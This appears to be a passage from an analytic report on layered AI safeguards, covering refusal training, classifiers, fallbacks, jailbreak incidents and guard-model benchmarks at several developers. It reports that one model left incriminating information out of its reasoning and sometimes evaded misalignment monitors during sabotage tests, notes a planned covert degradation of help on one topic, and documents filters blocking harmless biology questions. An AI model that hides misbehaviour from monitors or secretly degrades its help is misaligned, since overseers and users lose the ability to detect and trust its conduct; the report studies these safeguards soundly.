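| Topic classifier and reasoning model | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity misuse | In real time, by blocking replies |
| Misalignment monitor | Agents that exceed their instructions | Alongside the agent's work, sometimes after a harmful action |
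| Account review | Repeated or escalating misuse | After the monitors have flagged an account |

The misalignment monitor checks each action without making the agent wait, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. The monitor can then pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can review what happened and let the agent continue. Some businesses connect to the model in a way that treats each request separately, and in those cases the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically.

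OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company applies this monitor to all of Astra's tool use outside OpenAI, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to compute. That figure may not apply to customers' use of Astra, because OpenAI had not yet released the model and its post of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, discussed monitoring together with the security of its research environments.

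Monitors that read the chain of thought can also miss misbehavior that a model leaves out of its reasoning, and better refusal training doesn't fix this. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. Astra seems to misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary use, but the monitor may be less likely to detect it when it does.

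OpenAI's later accounts describe an increasingly layered system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of the models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews flagged work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers research, internal use and public release in turn. It separates blocking safeguards from monitoring, and discusses misuse and misalignment together under public release.

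### Measuring one layer at a time

Most of OpenAI's results come from tests of different layers on different prompts. The jailbreak table for GPT-6 covers only the model, the recall table for GPT-5.6 covers only the monitors, and SecureBio's refusal rates for Astra cover all the layers together. Nobody can combine these results to estimate what each layer adds. The monitors might easily catch the prompts that Astra failed to refuse, or they might miss them too.

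OpenAI set the monitors to a stricter policy than the model, so a block by the monitors doesn't always mean the model failed. A fair test would give the same prompts to the model alone and to the full system, then judge both against the same policy.

SecureBio came close to this with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17 with a new system card. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the same underlying model. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers turned off, another had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards, and others had the full production safeguards.

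With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio had not seen this in earlier models it tested without classifiers, including GPT-6 Astra. With the production safeguards on, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused. The classifiers therefore accounted for nearly all of the early version's refusals, and testing only with the safeguards on would not have revealed that the model itself had almost stopped refusing.

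After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio didn't say in its summary what OpenAI changed. OpenAI may have trained the model further or changed its instructions. Refusals that depend on instructions could be easier to lose when a business supplies its own.

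## Claude Fable 5: one model released with two sets of filters

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply two refusal boundaries and chooses one for each account. Anthropic had already used filters for a similar purpose on June 9, 2026, when it released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has filters for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers in the Project Glasswing programme.

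Any refusals that Anthropic trained into Fable 5 are also in Mythos 5, so the filters account for most of the difference in what the two groups of users can do. This makes access easy to adjust. For example, Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on, without training another model. Relying on filters also makes their failure more serious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that Fable 5 without safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the public.

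### What the filters cover

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic built them by extending its earlier Constitutional Classifiers.

The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits and other steps of an attack, such as moving between machines inside a network, because the model can carry out those steps too. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of these tasks when the classifiers were blocking, but the tests included no attempts to evade the classifiers. An outside partner tested harmful single-message requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours,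 but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It widened the filter to most of biology and chemistry because the new model could do more scientific work. The model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

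Cybersecurity is too common in ordinary programming for Anthropic to block so broadly. In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
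| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, though the classifiers block some by mistake |

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, so their requests closely resemble an intruder's. Anthropic says testers and intruders differ only in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier usually can't check either, so Anthropic blocks both groups on Fable 5 and relies on vetting to let professionals use Mythos.

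### How the safety margin and fallback work together

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin helps a filter catch disguised requests. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and gives an undisguised harmful request 0.8. A disguise that lowers the score to 0.6 gets the request past a threshold of 0.7 but not past a threshold of 0.4. However, the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7. The margin wouldn't help against a disguise that the filter can't read at all, because such a request could score close to 0.

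Anthropic could set a large margin partly because a user whose request is blocked still gets an answer. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and at launch the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The safety of the fallback therefore doesn't depend entirely on Opus refusing them, although Opus also has its own safeguards.

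Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice when the model changes, and that Opus answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, web search results and saved memories, so a document can cause a fallback even if the user's message is harmless.

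Businesses that use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Otherwise, they receive a notice that the system stopped the request. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged for biology or distillation. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but some users also end up paying for requests blocked by mistake.

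Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That estimate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that its earlier classifiers flagged, because one session may contain hundreds of requests. The estimate is also an average over all users, most of whom rarely ask about biology or hacking.

### Blocked biology questions

Users soon found harmless questions that triggered a fallback. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. By the time the writer's article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

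*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, sent Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
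| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, had flagged just 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions.

The study emphasises that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but the samples are too small to establish a real difference. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The study also calls the blocks a misfire, but Anthropic later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier was mostly applying a very broad policy, so a more accurate classifier with the same policy would still have blocked the giraffe question.

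In cybersecurity, the problem seems to have been with practical work rather than textbook questions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so at least some of these fallbacks were false positives even under its own policy.

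Zvi Mowshowitz defends the launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by arguing that waiting for better filters would have left users with Opus for all of their requests instead of 5% of them. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 when Anthropic did, even for biologists, who could still choose Opus from the start. But users who chose Fable 5 could be worse off than if they had chosen Opus. In the MMLU test, for example, Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) returned an error instead of falling back to Opus, and according to the study, one such error can halt a larger automated job.

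### The safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic originally treated one subject, "frontier LLM development", differently. According to the system card, Fable 5 would give less effective help with work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and users wouldn't know when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the card's list of methods Anthropic could use: changing the prompt, applying steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or applying a small set of adjusted weights.

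These safeguards combined features of both layers. Anthropic's system detected the subject, as a filter does, but the model still wrote the reply, which was deliberately degraded. A tester counting refusals and blocks would have found none. Ready, a software developer, objected that a programmer who received bad advice couldn't tell whether the model was confused or a hidden policy had taken effect.

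Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports strong criticism from AI researchers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. The day after launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did. It then amended the system card to say that the limits no longer differed in kind from the model's other safeguards.

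*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, which describes a real trade-off. If users can see when a safeguard acts, attackers can test it repeatedly and learn where its boundary lies, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, and so could ship sooner with very few false positives. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned users to expect more false positives.

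Secrecy made the filter harder to probe, but it also prevented users from reporting mistakes. Although feedback from a filter helps attackers, it also helps legitimate users reword a request, change models or complain, and it lets outsiders check estimates such as the 0.03%.

### The June suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from accessing the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

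Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, so we have to infer its reasoning, mostly from Anthropic's account. It was probably concerned that filters were the main barrier between the public and the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If researchers could get past the filters within days, a hostile government or criminal group might do so too.

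Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained nothing unusual. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so a government that recalled models because of them would stop nearly all new releases.

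The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report did little harm. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone else might have used it to obtain something that weaker models couldn't produce. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has published little that would let outsiders check this. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 account. Developing exploits is in the high-risk category that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block.

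Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got past the restrictions on cyberattacks within days. Anthropic considered every bypass reported by the end of June minor, meaning that it let through requests in the safety margin or ambiguous ones, but not clearly harmful ones. Both descriptions can be accurate, because "jailbreak" covers anything from a blocked debugging question that gets through to a method that unlocks a whole class of attacks.

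Anthropic proposed a severity scale after the suspension and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
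- For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would rate highly, but the same output today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner can now detect the flaw.

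The Amazon finding would presumably be CJS-0 too, since Anthropic says weaker models could do the same tasks. The rule therefore builds Anthropic's position in the June dispute into the scale. It makes sense for rating what a jailbreak has already produced. But because scoring stops at the first question, assessors might never ask how many other tasks the technique unlocks, which a government probably most wants to know. They could still raise the level at their discretion.

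### Whether the new classifier stops variants

The retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining replies may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique. A high block rate on a known attack may not hold for altered versions, since the Granite Guardian models caught nearly everything inside a published jailbreak but did much worse once testers reworded it.

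Some indirect evidence suggests that the fix extends beyond the exact wording in the report. Anthropic reports that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so it must have learned something broader. It may also catch close variants, but a classifier can become stricter with ordinary code and still miss a disguised attack. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The Amazon researchers had bypassed the old safeguards, so this assessment is weak evidence that the new ones catch variants.

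In addition to using the classifier, Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks, and it looks for misuse after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do the latter. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

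On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Anthropic says that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed, and has helped improve its other classifiers. Self-assessment can therefore help Anthropic find a new variant, but only after someone has used it.

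Anthropic also has to keep conversations in order to review them later. When it launched Fable 5, it began requiring business customers' data to be stored for 30 days, including data from customers who used the model through other cloud companies. It said it would use the data only for safety. The storage requirement is a drawback of the safeguards that false-positive rates don't measure. In September, Anthropic exempted eligible customers while it developed a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

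### The August change to biology

Anthropic loosened the biology filter in early August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

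Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain school biology, and it could help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate. Raising the threshold alone would also have reduced fallbacks, but the filter would have missed more harmful requests. The detailed list of permitted uses makes a real improvement in the classifier more likely, since the launch policy had blocked whole subjects that were easy to recognise as harmless. But the 85% figure doesn't show how much protection Anthropic gave up,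 if any.

The June and August changes show roughly how quickly a developer can revise a filter. Anthropic had a new classifier and government approval 18 days after the suspension, while the biology change came about two months after launch. It made both changes without releasing a new model. Retraining the classifier was probably not the slowest step in August, since Anthropic also had to decide what to permit and consult experts. Loosening a filter may also need more testing than tightening it. A developer can test a fix for a known bypass against that bypass, but before permitting most medical questions, it has to check that harmful requests can't easily pass as medical ones.

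Even a finished update doesn't reach everyone at once. The new biology classifier went live in Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on August 6, and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again have identical weights. The largest change to the filters was in policy. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit development and scans of compiled programs to an Opus model. Anthropic had trained a classifier in June to block the vulnerability-finding in the Amazon report, but by September the company allowed much the same kind of work in a more capable model.

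Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says people using Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop comes from permitting vulnerability searches rather than from classifiers getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

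According to the system card, Anthropic widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. Fable 5.1's filters still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind, but this doesn't rule out less serious ones.

Anthropic also changed its API to guard against distillation. New accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, which prevents a known method of extracting that reasoning. Unlike a classifier, this rule doesn't depend on recognising an attacker's purpose, so rewording a request won't get around it. But it breaks software used by a small number of legitimate customers.

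Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the difference between their benchmark scores roughly measures how much the filters lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When a filter intervened, an Opus model completed the task, which probably explains at least part of the five-point gap, though some of it may be chance.

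Fable 5.2, released on November 9, keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company has expanded the programmes through which security and life sciences organisations can apply for Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a difference well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for its 5.1 results. This suggests that the filters barely reduce performance on the kinds of work in that test, but the test doesn't show how they affect a virologist's requests.

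According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 is now available. Opus 5.5 may be too capable to serve as the fallback. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, it scored 67.6% on a set of cybersecurity scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and it did better at protein design. If Anthropic wants the fallback model to lack dangerous abilities, it may have to keep using older models, and legitimate users whose requests fall back will get models that lag further behind the ones everyone else uses.

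## What other deployers run, and what it adds in delay and cost

Anthropic and OpenAI can plan their filters and refusal training together, but most businesses that offer an AI product use a model that another company trained, so their safeguards depend largely on how they obtain it. Many use a hosted model, such as Claude, whose developer runs filters that ordinary customers can't remove. Others rent a model through a cloud platform that lets each customer configure the filters. A business can also download and run a model whose weights the developer has published, known as an open-weight model. In that case, the only safeguards are the model's trained-in refusals unless the business adds a filter.

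### Default settings at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft applies default filters to every Azure OpenAI model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The defaults cover the four categories of harmful content and also check prompts for jailbreak attempts. Customers can change the severity level for each category. They can also choose to "annotate" instead of block, which reports what Azure detected but lets the text through.

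Google, by contrast, has loosened its filtering. In July 2024, people using AI Studio, its web tool for developers, could adjust the filters but not turn them off. By late 2025, the default for newer stable models was "Block none". According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

| Service | Active by default | What the customer can change |
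|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity, plus a jailbreak check on prompts | All of these |
| Other models rented per call through Azure | The same four categories, at medium severity for text models and the stricter low setting for image models | Filters are configurable for some types of deployment |
| Gemini API | Built-in protections against severe harms | Four more filters, which are off |
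| Open-weight model run by the deployer | No external filter | Everything |

The built-in protections cover subjects such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Customers can't disable them, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. At least some of this protection seems to come from an external filter, because Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists "prohibited content" among the reasons the service may reject a prompt.

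A business that changes supplier can lose a safety filter because the defaults differ. If it moves a customer-service assistant from Azure to Gemini and keeps the default settings, only the model's own training deals with moderately hateful text that Azure's filter would have blocked, and the application gives no sign of the change.

Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that Azure's stricter default filters sometimes block legitimate text, especially if it contains personal information, and suggested making a custom filter. Businesses that follow this advice no longer run the default, so we can't tell from the documentation how much filtering Azure customers actually use.

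A company can also add a filter at a gateway, the software that passes requests between its own programs and outside services. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* describes one that sends prompts and replies to Microsoft's filter. If that filter doesn't respond, the operator can have the gateway return an error to the user or "fail open", which lets the text through unchecked. Failing open keeps the product running during an outage but leaves it with only the model's trained-in refusals.

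### Differences among hosted models

Customers of a hosted model depend on how much its developer has invested in safeguards, which varies a lot. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The latter two both have the layered classifiers described earlier, though the test doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences other developers already run in production.

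Newer models still differ in how often jailbreaks succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt has a 5.7% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private, so developers can't train on them.

A provider can also change its safeguards after a customer has tested them. SecureBio regularly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most results stayed flat between October 6 and November 5, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A change this sudden in a released model looks more like a revised filter than new training, but SecureBio's chart doesn't establish the cause. This change helped customers,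 but one in the other direction would have broken a product that had worked the week before.

### The same model in an app and through an API

A model can also refuse different requests depending on whether people use its web app or its API. *Dual Standards* (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both. According to Circumvention Corpus, a collection of research summaries, GPT-4o judged 18% of web replies to be moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from OpenAI's.

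The size of the gap depends heavily on which model judges the replies. ChatGPT's web app moderated 1.4 times as often as the API according to GPT-4o, and 15.6 times as often according to Claude. With only 100 statements, the ratio can become very large when a judge labels very few API replies as moderated, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the external filters, because a web app also gives the model its own system prompt, which can change what the model itself declines. App and API safeguards can also change separately. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints from users that an August update made the Gemini app refuse harmless requests, but these complaints are weak evidence about the API. A business should therefore test the service it intends to use,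 because trying a few prompts in the public chatbot may give it the wrong impression of both safety and false positives.

### Open-weight models without a guard

It is unclear how many businesses that run open-weight models add a guard. Download counts are weak evidence, because a researcher who tests a guard once and a company that runs it on every request may each download it once. Without a guard, a business's protection depends greatly on the model.

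Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a safety test of 15 open-weight models on December 3. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena picked 735 harmful requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model worked as an agent with tools in an environment cut off from the internet and attempted every request five times.

The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. A business that picks a model for its price or speed may therefore get a far weaker safeguard than it expects.

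Repeating requests helped the attacker. MiniMax's model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five attempts, but the figure would be about 95% (1 − (1 − 0.442)^5) if each attempt had an independent 44.2% chance of success. The model evidently refuses some requests consistently and others only some of the time.

Arena's results also show that checking an agent's final reply is not enough. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first responded in words. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. A filter that read only the final message would find a refusal and miss the action. To prevent the action, the filter would have to check each tool call before the software carried it out.

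Arena hasn't yet tested closed models this way, so its figures can't show whether hosted models do better. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), written by Superagent and commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, compares Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models that had no added guards. The study first ran public benchmarks on all four models, then had an AI agent invent new attacks and adapt them to each model. Each round gave a score from 0 to 100, averaged across five areas: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, resisting planted instructions, protecting secrets and staying faithful to sources.

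| Model | Public benchmarks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 |

The exact scores in the last column are unreliable, because the agent tried only 12 to 15 attacks per model in each area and chose different ones for each model. The gap between Claude and the other three models is still large. The agent succeeded with 6 of 60 attacks on Claude and 27 of 64 on Kimi, the best of the three.

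Differences in training probably explain much of Claude's lead, though Superagent suggests that most of it comes from the filters around Claude, which it says is an interpretation rather than a result. Superagent gave no credit for requests that a provider blocked before the model saw them, so input filters can't account for the lead. Filters on the replies might, but the classifiers Anthropic has described mainly cover weapons and hacking. One of Claude's biggest leads was in protecting secrets, where none of 12 attacks succeeded, compared with 11 of 12 against DeepSeek. A business that added a typical guard to DeepSeek shouldn't expect to match Claude.

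Many of the failures were in the models' written reasoning, which the API returned along with the answer. A model would work through the forbidden content in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A deployer can prevent some of this harm without a classifier by hiding the reasoning from users, although the reasoning may still end up in the company's logs.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

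*Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1 by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces a Safety Index meant to rank hosted and open-weight models on one scale. The index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

Four of the index's five parts are adapted from public tests, including OR-Bench and FORTRESS, which has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts that experts wrote for Scale AI. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, and it plans to add more sophisticated ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand a patient attacker who looks for new methods.

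The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out most of the dual-use requests where hosted models differ most. For example, readers would learn little from it about whether a service blocks a virologist's ordinary questions.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters are active there. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This setup suits its aim of simulating what a motivated attacker could do, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers. The results are less useful to a company that wants to know how an open-weight model would perform with a classifier added.

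The design also can't separate the quality of a model's training from the effect of the filters around it. Suppose a hosted model and an open-weight model have equally good refusal training, and both decline 80% of harmful requests. If the hosted service also has a filter that stops half of the remaining requests, it refuses 90%. If an adversarial technique then lowers both models' own refusals to 50%, and the filter still stops half of the rest, the hosted service refuses 75% and the open-weight model 50%. The gap grows from 10 points to 25 even though the training is equally good. A hosted model that holds up better under attack may therefore have better training, a better filter or both.

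Artificial Analysis helpfully distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. When an open-weight model runs without classifiers, every refusal comes from the model. But when the API blocks a request to a hosted model, testers can't see what the model would have done, as happened in the biology tests by Weidener and colleagues.

AILuminate, an older benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, avoids part of this problem by listing "bare models" separately from systems with moderation. Mistral Large, for example, is listed as a system because it has a filter on its output. The separate lists prevent readers from accidentally comparing a bare model with a moderated system, but they are most useful to a deployer when the same model appears in both.

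### Which guard to add

A company adding a guard has many to choose from. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested guards from Nvidia, Meta, Alibaba, IBM, Google, OpenAI and AI2 on the same 7,232 prompts. Nvidia was a partner in the comparison and made several of the guards, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It concludes that no single guard is best, because some catch more harm but block more harmless text, and others do the reverse. It recommends a permissive guard for social platforms and creative tools, where blocked requests annoy legitimate users, and a restrictive one for uses such as clinical tools or child safety.

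The headline score is the average F1 on three public datasets. It needs careful reading because F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which come from a public chatbot demo, are toxic, while 200 of the 450 in XSTest are unsafe. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both datasets would have an F1 of about 92 on XSTest but only 70 on ToxicChat, where the larger share of harmless prompts produces more false alarms for every harmful prompt caught. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless ones allowed. A deployer can combine those two figures with an estimate of its own harmful traffic.

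The test prompts are also well known. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets, from a different index because models were scoring close to the maximum on it. Young found that Qwen3Guard did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, and Artificial Analysis tested a guard from the same family. The comparison didn't test how well the guards check replies or handle the disguises and languages covered earlier.

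Artificial Analysis had to write a separate policy for each of three guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. The ShieldGemma policy covered a wider range of harms than Google designed the model to judge. A deployer could get quite different results with these guards by writing a better policy.

Artificial Analysis measured most guards' latency on high-end Nvidia chips, sending one request at a time. Delays would be longer on a busy service with older hardware, where requests would also have to wait in a queue. OpenAI's moderation service runs only on OpenAI's computers, so its times include the network round trip, while the other guards' times don't. The fairest comparisons are between two modes of the same product, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that reasons first. Artificial Analysis tested Granite Guardian and two of Nvidia's guards in both modes,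 so a deployer can judge whether reasoning improves the verdict enough to justify the extra time.

### How long users have to wait

The delay a user notices depends as much on where the filter runs as on how fast it is. In an example with invented times, a model takes 0.4 seconds to produce its first word, then writes 50 tokens per second, so it finishes a 300-token answer after 6.4 seconds. An input filter takes 0.15 seconds. An output filter takes 0.2 seconds to check a whole answer, or 0.05 seconds to check 25 tokens.

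| Arrangement | First words appear (seconds) | Answer complete (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.40 | 6.40 |
| Input filter runs before the model | 0.55 | 6.55 |
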